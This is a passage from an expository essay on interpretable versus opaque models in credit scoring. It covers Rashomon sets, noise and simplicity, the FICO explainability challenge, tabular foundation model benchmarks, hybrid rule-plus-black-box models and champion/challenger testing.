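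The argument depends mostly on the closeness assumption, which implies that even the best complex model has a simple neighbour that is only slightly worse, however few good models there are. A larger Rashomon set gives the analyst more simple models to choose from, but its size doesn't show whether δ is small. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend the assumption by noting that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. But that deeper tree may be far too large to read, and the analyst has to check on data whether a five-level tree comes close to it.

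### The experiments on 38 datasets

Semenova and colleagues ran five algorithms on 38 public classification datasets, most with 15 to 25 columns. Two, logistic regression and a standard decision-tree method called CART, produce fairly simple models. The other three were random forests, gradient boosting and support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries between classes.

Nobody can count the good models in a class that large, so the researchers used fully grown decision trees of depth seven as a stand-in. They sampled 250,000 trees for each split of the data and counted a tree as good if its error was within five points of the lowest error any of the five algorithms reached.

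On the datasets with the largest Rashomon ratios, the five algorithms had training accuracies within about five points of each other, and test accuracy stayed within about five points of training accuracy. None of the 38 datasets had both a large ratio and algorithms that performed differently. Small ratios were less informative. The ratio was small on a banknote dataset where every algorithm did well, but also on a dataset that uses brain-wave readings to tell whether a person's eyes are open, where performance varied widely.

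This suggests an easy test, which is to run several different algorithms. If they reach similar accuracy on both training and test data, a search for a simple model is probably worth the effort. The test cannot prove that the Rashomon set is large, as the banknotes example shows. It is also partly redundant if the algorithms include logistic regression, because an analyst who sees logistic regression match gradient boosting has already found a fairly simple model. "Similar" in these experiments means within five points, so one model could still be more accurate by a margin that matters to a lender.

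An earlier version of the work, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), offers a way to decide how complex the model should be. Semenova, Rudin and Parr enlarged the class of models step by step on 52 datasets. On all of them, the lowest error fell at first and then levelled off, after which the Rashomon ratio dropped. The bend between the two phases marks roughly where more complexity stops helping.

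The ratios look tiny. A "large" one was about 10⁻³⁷ percent, against 0.0053 percent in the random-draw calculation. Most of this gap comes from how the leaves are labelled. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and each can predict yes or no, so there are 2¹²⁸ ways to label the tree. The researchers sampled only trees whose leaves had the labels that best fit the training data, which is one labelling in 2¹²⁸, or 2.94 × 10⁻³⁷ percent.

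The ratio for a credit card dataset was the same number, 2.9387 × 10⁻³⁷ percent, so essentially every tree they sampled must have been good. The same division gives between 47 and 75 percent of the sampled trees for the three other large ratios they display, and 0.03 percent for the banknotes. A "large" Rashomon set is therefore a tiny fraction of all trees, but it can be most of the trees that have sensible labels.

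The credit card result is less encouraging than it looks. A tree whose leaves all predict the majority outcome for their cases can't do worse on the training data than a rule that predicts the more common outcome for everyone. If that constant rule is within five points of the best model, every such tree is in the Rashomon set. This probably happened with the credit card data. A simple model is then certain to exist, because approving everyone is one, but it doesn't help a lender distinguish between applicants.

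### Why noise favours simple models

Two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one loses a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that this kind of chance in outcomes, or noise, leads analysts to simple models that perform well.

Noise makes a model's measured error less stable. If a model is wrong at rate *e*, the variance of its error on one case is *e*(1 − *e*), which is largest when *e* is one half. If chance flips each outcome with probability ρ, the error rate becomes (1 − 2ρ)*e* + ρ. At ρ = 25 percent, the error rate of the best rule in the loan example rises from 27 to 38.5 percent, and the variance rises from 0.197 to 0.237.

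With higher variance, training results are a poorer guide to later performance. Let *M* be the number of models in the Rashomon set for true error, and σ² the largest variance among them. For every model in the set, with probability at least 1 − ε,

true error − training error ≤ (2/3*n*) ln(*M*/ε) + √((2σ²/*n*) ln(*M*/ε))

For a million good models, 1,000 records and ε at 1 percent, the limit is 7 points if the highest error rate in the set is 10 percent, and 10 points if it is 30 percent. An analyst who checks the model on held-out data sees this gap and switches to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this process by adding noise to four datasets and using cross-validation, a repeated test on held-out data, to choose the depth of a CART tree. As the noise increased, the chosen trees became shallower, and gradient boosting also ended up with fewer trees.

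The simpler class then has a higher Rashomon ratio. The paper proves that adding a level to a decision tree creates bad trees much faster than good ones if every leaf of a good tree has a clear majority and some columns are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. In the paper's experiments with trees on 14 datasets and linear models on six, the ratio fell as the models became more complex.

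Noise can enlarge the Rashomon set even if the model class stays the same, which leaves more room for simple models but also for unreasonable ones. In the loan example, flipping 25 percent of outcomes halves the differences in accuracy between rules, so the five-point set grows from three rules to six. One of the added rules accepts everyone, and another refuses only people who paid late and have low card use, which makes no sense as lending policy.

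Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, work out how much simplification to expect. Analysts often choose the model with the lowest value of

error + λ × complexity

where complexity might be the number of leaves and λ is the penalty for each. With noisy outcomes the error term is (1 − 2ρ)*e* + ρ. The constant ρ doesn't affect the choice, and dividing the rest by 1 − 2ρ gives

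*e* + (λ / (1 − 2ρ)) × complexity

So noise has the same effect as a heavier penalty on complexity. At ρ = 25 percent the penalty doubles.

Suppose the bank scores each rule by its errors plus 1.5 points for each fact it uses, and picks the rule with the lowest score. On clean outcomes, the two-fact rule wins with 27 + 3 = 30, against 29 + 1.5 = 30.5 for late payment alone. With the noise, the one-fact rule wins with 41, against 41.5 for the two-fact rule. But it still makes 29 errors on clean outcomes, against 27 for the rule it replaced. Boner and colleagues prove that whenever noise makes the best model simpler, the simpler model fits the clean outcomes worse. The extra pattern is still in the data, and a critic that doesn't have to be short could use it if there were enough records to learn it from.

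In Boner and colleagues' experiments on recidivism and credit data, the best trees lost leaves about as fast as the formula predicts, while accuracy on clean test data stayed fairly stable. They also list how many leaves a tree needs to match black-box accuracy on eight of these datasets. It needs four on the German credit data, five on COMPAS and the FICO lending data, and ten, the most of the eight, on a recidivism dataset.

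Noise can produce a large Rashomon set, but Semenova, Rudin and Parr also found large sets on some datasets that models predict almost perfectly. In a numerical study of two overlapping bell curves, one for each outcome, they found that the set is smallest when the centres are about two standard deviations apart. It grows as the curves move closer together, which makes prediction harder, or further apart, which makes prediction easier.

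### The FICO challenge

In April 2018, the US credit-scoring company FICO announced an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with several universities (FICO, 2018). The task was to predict default from data on about 10,000 loan applicants. In *Many Good Models Leads To…*, Rudin lists some of the 23 columns, including the age of the oldest account, the number of accounts ever 60 days late and an external risk estimate. Rudin and colleagues describe the applicants as an unusually risky group, about half of whom defaulted.

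Accounts of the rules differ slightly. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, entrants were supposed to build a complicated black box and explain it, but one team ignored this and submitted a model that people could read. FICO describes the task more broadly, as building models that were both highly accurate and explainable.

The team that sent the readable model was Rudin's, from Duke University. Its model sorts the columns into categories, such as delinquencies or accounts in good standing, gives each category a small score of its own, and combines those scores in a second small model. IBM also entered a readable model, whose low AUC came up earlier. Rudin and colleagues compare the Duke model with standard methods over ten splits of the data, and add two readable models that newer algorithms produced in seconds:

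| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke two-layer model (readable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Sum of scores for 11 columns (readable) | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Decision tree with seven leaves (readable) | about 72% | not given |
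| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The accuracies vary by about two points from split to split, so the ranking of the top models means little. But plain logistic regression does as well as any of the black boxes.

*Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*, from NYU Tandon, reports that FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. The top score went to the team whose explanations were most useful to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, taking into account how long the explanations took to read. The prizes therefore don't show which kind of model was more accurate. The evidence on accuracy is in the table, which comes from Rudin's group.

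The result had a precedent at the same company. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), wrote a reply to Breiman's 2001 argument. Rudin quotes it at length. Hoadley had found that every scorecard with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data. His best scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

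Models with nearly equal accuracy on the FICO data rely on different variables. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling the external risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 percent and the Duke model's by 1 percent. Scrambling the number of recent credit inquiries raised the boosted trees' loss by 1 percent and the Duke model's by 8 percent. A boosted critic checking the Duke model would therefore bring in different information without being more accurate.

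### Finding every good tree

A bank that wants a readable model can now list nearly all the good ones of a given kind. This was impractical until recently because, even with only 20 yes-or-no columns, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. TreeFARMS, an algorithm from 2022, was the first to find every good tree. It stops searching a branch once that branch can't lead to a good tree, and it stores results for groups of records that come up repeatedly. The stored results can fill a computer's memory.

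Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give up the guarantee of finding every good tree in exchange for speed. Their algorithm, PRAXIS, starts with a budget, which is the highest total of errors and leaf penalties that a tree may have and still count as good. It tries each column as the first split, uses a fast method to build a decent tree for each of the two resulting groups of records, and adds the two trees' totals. If the sum is over budget, PRAXIS drops that split. Otherwise it repeats the process inside each group with the remaining budget, and raises one group's budget when it finds a tree with a lower total for the other.

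Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the budget, but it can miss some trees that qualify, because the fast method may overestimate how much of the budget a split would use. The table compares PRAXIS with two exact algorithms, TreeFARMS and SORTeD, for trees of depth five. A dash means the method exceeded the limit of 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data | Records | Yes-or-no columns | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
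|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 0.09 s |
| Home-equity credit | 2,502 | 65 | – | 52 s | 0.4 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 min | 11 min | 0.8 s |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | – | 18 h | 26 s |
| Customer churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h | 35 s |
| Particle physics | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | 40 min |

Heile and colleagues could compare PRAXIS with the complete list of good trees on 22 datasets. PRAXIS found at least 98 percent of those trees on average, and all of them on the larger credit dataset. Nobody can make this comparison on problems where the exact methods fail.

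With such a list, a lender can look for a tree that its loan officers find sensible, or one whose predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise, without training a new model for each request. Rudin and colleagues show an interactive display of 1,365 good trees for COMPAS.

But the list contains trees that are close to the best *tree*. If the best tree of depth five were four points behind gradient boosting, PRAXIS would quickly return many trees that were all about four points behind. The bank needs a black box as a benchmark to measure any such gap, and Rudin and colleagues recommend training one first and then trying to match it with a modern readable method. CART, which dates from the 1980s, rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, so a critic tested against a CART tree could look valuable only because the tree was poor.

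### Rudin's claim and the case against it

In 2018, Rudin claimed only that simple models often do as well as complex ones on tables with meaningful columns. In 2025, Rudin went further and held that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" the Occam dilemma. Rudin argued that neural networks had transformed work on images and language, where the right answer for a given input is fixed, but had made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

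For a simple model to match a complex one, Rudin says, there must be enough noise to produce many good models, and the simple class must be able to approximate the complex one. She also counts more models as simple than Breiman did, including carefully optimised trees and additive models. Additive models sum a separate curve for each column, so the risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off. Breiman compared black boxes with straight-line models and CART trees, and Rudin thinks this explains the tradeoff he saw.

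The best objection is that noise makes a complex model's lead smaller and harder to detect, but doesn't remove it. For example, the right decision might depend on ten yes-or-no facts with no regular pattern, so that each of the 1,024 combinations has its own answer, and chance might then flip 20 percent of outcomes. With enough records, a complex model can learn the answers and be right 80 percent of the time. No simple model would come close, and a tree with eight leaves would do little better than a coin toss. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that Rashomon sets can be tiny when a complicated function fixes the labels exactly, and adding chance to such a function doesn't make it simple.

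Real lending data are surely more regular than that, and the FICO results suggest that any remaining lead is small. But an analyst needs enough records to detect a small lead. Suppose a complex model is three points more accurate than a card on outcomes free of chance. Flipping 20 percent of outcomes reduces the lead to 1.8 points. If the models disagree on 10 percent of cases, the standard error of that lead is about one point with 1,000 test cases, so the analyst could easily miss it and choose the card. With 100,000 cases the standard error is 0.1 points and the lead is clear. The limit on the gap between training and true error shrinks in the same way. With 100,000 records instead of 1,000, the earlier figures of 7 and 10 points fall below one. A large bank is therefore under much less pressure to choose a simple model than the noise argument implies.

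The supporting evidence is also narrow. Most of it measures overall accuracy or AUC on tabular data with noisy outcomes, at the sample sizes of public datasets. Rudin co-wrote all the theoretical papers behind the argument. She is open about its scope, and writes of language problems in her slides, "I don't know the answer". According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she recently advised institutions that they have no justification for defaulting to black boxes where readable models perform just as well. That is hard to dispute, but each institution still has to establish whether readable models perform as well on its own problem, and the two kinds of model do not always tie on current benchmarks.

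If the two models are equally accurate, the critic may still be useful. The FICO models reached similar accuracy using different columns, and by the earlier arithmetic an equally accurate critic helps if the reviewer picks the right model more than half the time when they disagree. Noise makes that harder for the reviewer too. If the file doesn't contain what decides whether a borrower will repay, the loan officer who reads it may do no better than chance at choosing between the models.

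## If the opaque model is more accurate, why not let it decide?

On the FICO data, readable models were about as accurate as the black boxes of 2018, but black boxes have improved since then. In a large 2026 comparison on loan data, the most accurate models were a new kind of neural network, which beat logistic regression by about five points of AUC. A lender might reasonably ask why a model that much better should only flag decisions instead of making them.

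### Tabular foundation models

The new networks are tabular foundation models, which their developers pretrain on many tables and which then predict on a new table without retraining. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, describe how this works. In most cases the pretraining tables are artificial. A program draws a random mechanism linking some columns to an outcome, generates a table from it, and hides the outcome in some of the rows. The network predicts the hidden outcomes from the rest of the table, and training adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. After millions of such tables, the network approximates

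*p*(outcome of the new case | facts of the new case, table of past cases)

which is the chance of default given everything in the bank's records, averaged over the mechanisms that could have produced those records.

A bank gives the network a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, plus the new applicant's details, and gets back a probability. Nobody fits a formula to the bank's data, so there is nothing like a scorecard to print. The prediction depends on both the pretrained weights and the borrowers in the table.

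Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, worked out roughly what some of these networks do. TabPFNv2 acts much like a vote among past cases, weighted by a learned similarity. TabICLv2 averages the past cases for each outcome and picks the outcome whose average is closest to the new case. The two networks are almost equally accurate on 49 datasets, at 85.4 and 86.4 percent. But the weighted vote only approximates TabPFNv2, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of probabilities. If a bank gave applicants the vote as the reason for its decision, Rudin's objection that an explanation of a black box is sometimes wrong would apply.

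### The gap on loan data

Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, each with 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers and a default rate of 6.7 to 40 percent. They tuned the conventional methods but ran the foundation models with default settings. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets for four of the methods, including CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

| Model | AUC | Squared error | Average forecast compared with actual default rate |
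|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.764 | 0.125 | 1.4 points too low |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 0.760 | 0.127 | 0.7 points too low |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.133 | 1.3 points too high |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.144 | 0.1 points too low |

TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, but the median lead was only one point. Baesens and colleagues treat differences of up to one point as too small to matter, and they estimate a 57 percent probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost by more than that. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets, and they estimate the corresponding probability at 87 percent.

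One of the 14 datasets contains the 150,000 borrowers that Chi and Birbil used to build the card in the loan example. TabPFN-3's AUC on that dataset was only 0.4 percent higher than CatBoost's. Its lead was about 4.5 percent on two datasets with fewer than 6,000 borrowers, but the largest lead, 5.9 percent, was on a dataset of 100,000.

These results count against Rudin's 2025 statement that neural networks had made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems. Default is a noisy outcome, and neural networks now predict it best. The benchmark hardly tests her main claim, that a readable model can usually do as well, because it includes no scorecard, single decision tree or additive model.

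Logistic regression is a weak stand-in for all of these. In its plain form, each extra unit in a column changes the estimated log-odds by the same amount. A scorecard divides a column into bands, so it can follow a risk that rises and then levels off. The regression also isn't always readable. Baesens and colleagues compress very wide tables, including one with 2,986 columns, into at most 99 mixtures of the original columns, and a loan officer can't interpret a weight on such a mixture. The five-point gap is therefore the opaque model's lead over a basic statistical model. Its lead over a good readable model is probably smaller, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

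The gap also depends on how much data the lender has. When the researchers cut nine large datasets down to 750 borrowers each, TabPFN-3 led logistic regression by 2.7 points. On six large datasets with a default rate of 15 percent, it led by 6.7 points. Removing defaulters until the rate was 0.25 percent reduced that lead to 2.9 points, and CatBoost fell behind logistic regression. This fits the earlier argument that simple models do best when there is too little data to show a finer pattern. A lender with few defaults on record therefore shouldn't use boosting as its only benchmark.

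For a critic, the last column of the table matters as much as the AUC. It shows that TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets. A critic with that bias would flag too many refusals and too few approvals as doubtful. A lender with enough known outcomes can correct the bias by recalibrating the forecasts against them.

The squared errors give a rough idea of how often such a critic would object. If TabPFN-3 were calibrated given both models' forecasts, the 0.019 gap between its mean squared error and that of logistic regression would equal the mean squared difference between their forecasts. The forecasts would then typically differ by about 14 percentage points, which is large enough for the models to put many applicants on opposite sides of a 10 percent limit.

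Which models are most accurate is still changing. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight foundation models on 171 classification datasets. TabFM, which Baesens and colleagues did not include, did better than the other seven and tuned boosted trees, even after the researchers replaced half of its main layers with a single linear step. Cutting layers reduces the compute needed to run a model, but the smaller network is still far too complex to read.

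### What a point of AUC means for borrowers

A model whose AUC is one point higher than another's correctly ranks about one more pair of borrowers in every 100, where one borrower in each pair defaulted and the other repaid. Lenders decide on each applicant separately, so the AUC difference is a poor guide to how many people would get a different decision.

Baesens and colleagues also report results for yes-or-no decisions, which make the conversion possible. They give each model's recall, here the share of defaulters it refuses, and its balanced accuracy, the average of that share and the share of repayers it accepts. Doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting the recall gives the share of repayers accepted. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,200 would default, a rate close to the benchmark average.

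| Model | Defaulters refused (of 2,200) | Repayers refused (of 7,800) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1,484 | 2,267 |
| CatBoost | 1,441 | 2,379 |
| Logistic regression | 1,426 | 2,863 |

In every 10,000 decisions, switching from CatBoost to TabPFN-3 stops 43 more bad loans and refuses 112 fewer good borrowers. That is 155 better decisions, with a gain of 1.5 AUC points. Switching from logistic regression to TabPFN-3 gives 654 better decisions, with a gain of five points. In this benchmark, one AUC point therefore corresponds to a little over 100 better decisions per 10,000.

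The counts show the scale of the effect, but a lender shouldn't expect these exact figures, because the researchers set each model's cut-off to balance the share of defaulters caught against the share of refusals that were right. At those cut-offs, even TabPFN-3 refuses more than a third of applicants. A lender would set the cut-off by profit and probably refuse fewer. Counting correct decisions would also be a poor way to compare the models, since a lender who approved all 10,000 applicants would be right in about 7,800 cases, more than with any of the three models.

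### Where readable models keep up

Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each column, are a stronger test of how much readability reduces accuracy. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists several modern versions. The explainable boosting machine builds its curves from boosted trees, and other methods use a small neural network for each curve. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model pretrained to read a table and output a curve for each column in a single pass.

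Broad benchmarks can put interpretable models at a disadvantage. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) includes an explainable boosting machine in a comparison on 55 datasets, but turns off the terms that combine two columns, to save computing time. The paper notes that this may understate what the method can do.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested the method more fairly in a clinical study, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to identify those who had had a heart attack. They tested ten models and decided in advance to disregard differences of less than half an AUC point. The explainable boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.843, CatBoost and the foundation model TabICL both reached 0.844, and even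 logistic regression reached 0.841.

The choice of columns mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of this survey reported AUCs near 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got the same figure by including two columns that record what often follows from heart disease, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest scan. Without those columns, every model's AUC fell by about five points, while the best and worst models were less than half a point apart.

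The study is limited evidence for readable models in general. It did not test TabPFN-3, and the older TabPFN v2 worked from samples of 10,000 people at a time. The boosting machine also used 37 columns and some combinations of them, so a doctor could read any one of its curves but could not work out a score by hand. Still, a hospital with these data would gain almost nothing by letting an opaque model decide. TabICL also took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the readable model took a tenth of a second.

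It is less clear whether an opaque critic would help there. The tree-based models' predictions correlated with the readable model's at about 0.99, so a boosted critic's predictions would rarely differ enough to raise a flag. The foundation models' predictions correlated at only 0.83, so they would differ more often. But the foundation models were no more accurate, and by the earlier arithmetic about half of their flags would be right. Some of the lower correlation may be due only to a difference in scale, because the researchers gave heart-attack cases extra weight when they trained the other models but not the foundation models.

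### The case for letting the opaque model decide

If a bank really has to choose between plain logistic regression and TabPFN-3, choosing the readable model mostly harms applicants who would have repaid. In the example, nearly 600 of every 10,000 applicants lose a loan they would have repaid so that the bank can use a formula people can read, and explaining a wrong refusal doesn't get them the loan.

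Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that understanding a model's inner workings should not be the deciding test for whether an institution may use it. A hospital doesn't need a theory of a surgeon's thinking before it lets her operate. It relies on exams and supervised practice, watches her results, and can withdraw her right to practise. They would treat AI similarly and approve a particular use of a model if it meets six conditions:

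- The approval covers a defined task.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- The institution monitors results after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected can get reasons and appeal.
- There is a procedure for withdrawing the model.

Each condition scores 1 if the institution meets it and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so excellent test results can't make up for the lack of an appeal.

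Some of the evidence from credit and medicine supports them. A model with a strong average record can still do badly on a given task. TabICLv2 came first on five of the 14 loan datasets but 29th out of 33 on another, so a bank has to test it on its own borrowers however well anyone understands how it works. Institutions can also find and repair some faults from outputs alone. In the heart-attack study, a single cut-off caught a far smaller share of heart attacks in women than in men. Setting a separate cut-off for each sex reduced the difference in detection rates from 12.7 percentage points to 1.1 for XGBoost, an opaque boosted model. Editing the readable model's curves worked about equally well.

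But Konrad and colleagues are arguing against a different demand from Rudin's. They object to making institutions explain how a complex network works internally before using it, while she wants institutions to use a model that needs no explanation. The surgeon comparison is weaker against her view, because no hospital can hire a surgeon whose every judgement is open to inspection, but a bank can use an inspectable scorecard. If the scorecard is nearly as accurate as the network, the bank can inspect its decisions while giving up little accuracy, and it can still monitor the results.

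### Late outcomes and missing reasons

Checking a model's outputs instead of its workings is easiest when each output can be checked immediately. A proof checker, for example, can verify a mathematical proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Loan decisions can't be checked this way, because a lender finds out only later whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have. Baesens and colleagues list the missing outcomes for rejected applicants among the reasons a foundation model might fail on a particular portfolio.

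A bank can find out whether applicants its scorecard would refuse would repay by approving some of them. If it approves 200 to whom the opaque model gives a 4 percent risk of default, about eight will default if the model is right, and about 18 if their true risk is 9 percent. That difference is large enough that the trial would probably show which figure is closer to the truth. But the trial would take two years, test only that group, and depend on the economy and the model staying much the same in the meantime.

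A scorecard is also harder to judge when outcomes arrive late, but people can find some of its faults without waiting for them. On the day the bank adopts the loan card, anyone who reads it can object to its single penalty for all late payments. In an opaque model, a fault of that kind may stay hidden until enough loans have defaulted.

Monitoring is also where practice falls furthest short. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, only 62 of which had documents containing a prospective study of performance after release. They rate the monitoring of credit models as weak too. They judge an application by its weakest condition, so credit does poorly by their own standard.

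The condition on appeals also makes reasons necessary, because a refused applicant has to know what to dispute. The law often entitles her to reasons as well. Konrad and colleagues argue that a bank can give useful ones without opening the model, for example by telling an applicant what change in her file would have got her the loan. Such a reason is true of her file, but it doesn't show whether the model treats others in her position the same way, which she can check on a scorecard.

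For uses where no adequate check exists, they would not let the model decide alone, but they would let it support a named person who is accountable for the decision. That is close to using the model as a critic, except that a critic starts with a readable decision to check.

### Hybrid models

A bank could also use a hybrid model, in which readable rules decide the cases they can handle well and a black box decides the rest. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, define the model's transparency as the share of cases the rules decide. Their training method searches for rules that keep errors low, use few conditions and cover many cases. The user sets weights to control how much accuracy to give up for coverage.

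In a test on census data, the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Two rules covered 71.6 percent of people, and the black box, a set of boosted trees, handled everyone else. One rule predicts a lower income for anyone who is 41 or younger, has no capital gains, works under 40 hours a week and is not married. The combination was 85.0 percent accurate, compared with 85.6 percent for the black box alone.

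The hybrid is less appealing when compared with the other readable models in the same paper. An ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves also reached 85.0 percent, and it gave everyone a readable decision. The hybrid's advantage was brevity, since two rules are easier to remember than a tree.

The amount of accuracy lost by having rules handle more cases varied widely across Wang and Lin's other datasets. In a survey of young people exposed to violence, rules could handle about 80 percent of cases with no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly beyond that. For predicting which drivers would accept a coupon, and which people New York police would frisk after stopping them, accuracy fell steadily as rules handled more cases. The gap between the two kinds of model was widest on the coupon data, where the best black box reached 77.4 percent accuracy and the best readable model 67.8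 percent, although the readable methods did not include the newer optimised trees that Rudin recommends.

Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, build the readable part one rule at a time. At each step, their algorithm picks from the rules that would cover a reasonable number of the cases not yet covered, and adds the one with the lowest share of mistakes. Once the list covers as many cases as the user wants, the black box decides the rest.

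They prove that if the best possible list has *k* rules, covers a share *c* of cases and is wrong on a share *b* of those, the algorithm finds one with at most 4*k* rules, coverage of at least *c*/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4*b*. This guarantee is loose. If a five-rule list could cover 80 percent of cases with a 5 percent mistake rate, the guarantee still allows a 20-rule list that covers only 40 percent with a 20 percent mistake rate.

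In practice the lists did much better than that. For each of 13 datasets, Frost and colleagues took the longest list that kept the total error within half a point of the black box's on validation data. These are some of the results on test data:

| Data | Rules | Cases the rules decide | Accuracy of hybrid | Accuracy of black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 15 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| FICO loans | 28 | 98.4% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
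| Spam email | 20 | 90.6% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Bank marketing (63 columns) | 14 | 66.6% | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| Diabetes | 4 | 62.6% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| Heart disease | 1 | 12.4% | 81.9% | 82.1% |

Across all 13, the rules decided a median of 80.1 percent of cases, with a median accuracy loss of 0.2 points. On the COMPAS and FICO data, the rules decided almost every case, which agrees with Rudin's finding that short models match black boxes there. An institution with such data could drop the black box. The heart-disease result is at the other extreme, since seven in eight patients would get a decision without a readable reason.

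These lists improve on explanations added afterwards because the rules actually determine the decisions. Two people who first match the same rule get the same answer. But the people no rule covers are generally the hard cases, and they may have the most cause to ask for a reason. Frost and colleagues accept that a hybrid may be unsuitable where regulators require an explanation for everyone.

### How a hybrid differs from a critic

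Both arrangements combine a readable model with an opaque one, but the loan card example shows how they differ. Suppose that in a hybrid, the card approves anyone with 9 points or fewer and refuses anyone with 18 or more, while the black box decides the cases in between with a limit of 10 percent. In the critic arrangement, the card's cut-off and the rule for flags stay as before.

| Points | Black box's estimate | Hybrid | Critic |
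|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | Black box approves | Critic flags the refusal and an officer settles it |
| 12 | 16% | Black box refuses | Refusal stands, with the card's points as the reason |
| 20 | 5% | Card refuses | Critic flags the refusal and an officer settles it |

In the hybrid, the two applicants with 12 points get opposite answers, and nobody can tell them why. The applicant with 20 points gets a readable refusal, but the black box's low estimate doesn't affect it. A hybrid therefore can't correct the confident mistakes of its readable part, which are the mistakes a critic is most useful for. A critic is used to check every case without deciding any. Its disadvantage is the cost of reviewers, whom a hybrid doesn't need.

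### Choosing an arrangement

A readable model should decide alone where careful testing finds that an opaque model is not meaningfully more accurate, as in the heart-attack survey. The tests have to compare the opaque model with the best readable model the institution can build, not with plain logistic regression.

The case for letting the opaque model decide is strongest when it is much more accurate than the interpretable one, the results are soon known whichever way it decides, mistakes are easy to undo, and nobody is owed an explanation. A spam filter is a good example. Users soon notice junk in the inbox, and they can check the spam folder for messages the filter removed by mistake.

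A large accuracy gap also makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on the opaque model's decisions. In the loan benchmark, TabPFN-3 was six percentage points more accurate than logistic regression at the researchers' cut-offs. If the two models disagreed on 20 percent of applicants, TabPFN-3 would be right in about 65 percent of those cases. A loan officer who resolved those cases correctly less often than that would make the decisions less accurate than if TabPFN-3 decided alone, though the bank might accept the loss to give every applicant a reason.

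Hybrids suit work with many easy cases and too few staff to review the rest, provided the institution is allowed to leave some decisions unexplained. A critic suits decisions like the loan refusal, where everyone is owed a reason and outcomes are learned late or never. For a critic to be useful, the opaque model must catch errors that the best available scorecard still makes, and reviewers must be able to get information that neither model has, for instance by phoning the applicant to ask why a payment was late.

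## What has the use of challenger models in credit scoring shown?

Banks have tested their credit models against challenger models for decades, so lending should be the best place to learn whether an opaque model catches errors that an interpretable one makes. There is plenty of evidence that banks run these tests, but very little about the results. In the most detailed published case, the challenger largely agreed with the bank's own model.

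### Contests and benchmarks

Bankers use the word "challenger" for two practices. In one, a lender tests a challenger against the model or policy in use, called the champion, and may replace the champion with it. According to FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, the lender tries the challenger on a subset of customers and compares the results with the champion's. If the challenger does better, it becomes the champion, and the lender tests new challengers against it. FICO launched TRIAD, a credit-management system that runs such tests, in the mid-1980s.

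A bank that wants to raise credit-card limits, for example, can give the higher limits to a random sample of customers and compare their spending and missed payments with those of customers on the old limits. This gives strong evidence because the challenger makes real decisions and the bank sees the results. But an opaque challenger tested this way would decide what some customers get, which a critic must not do.

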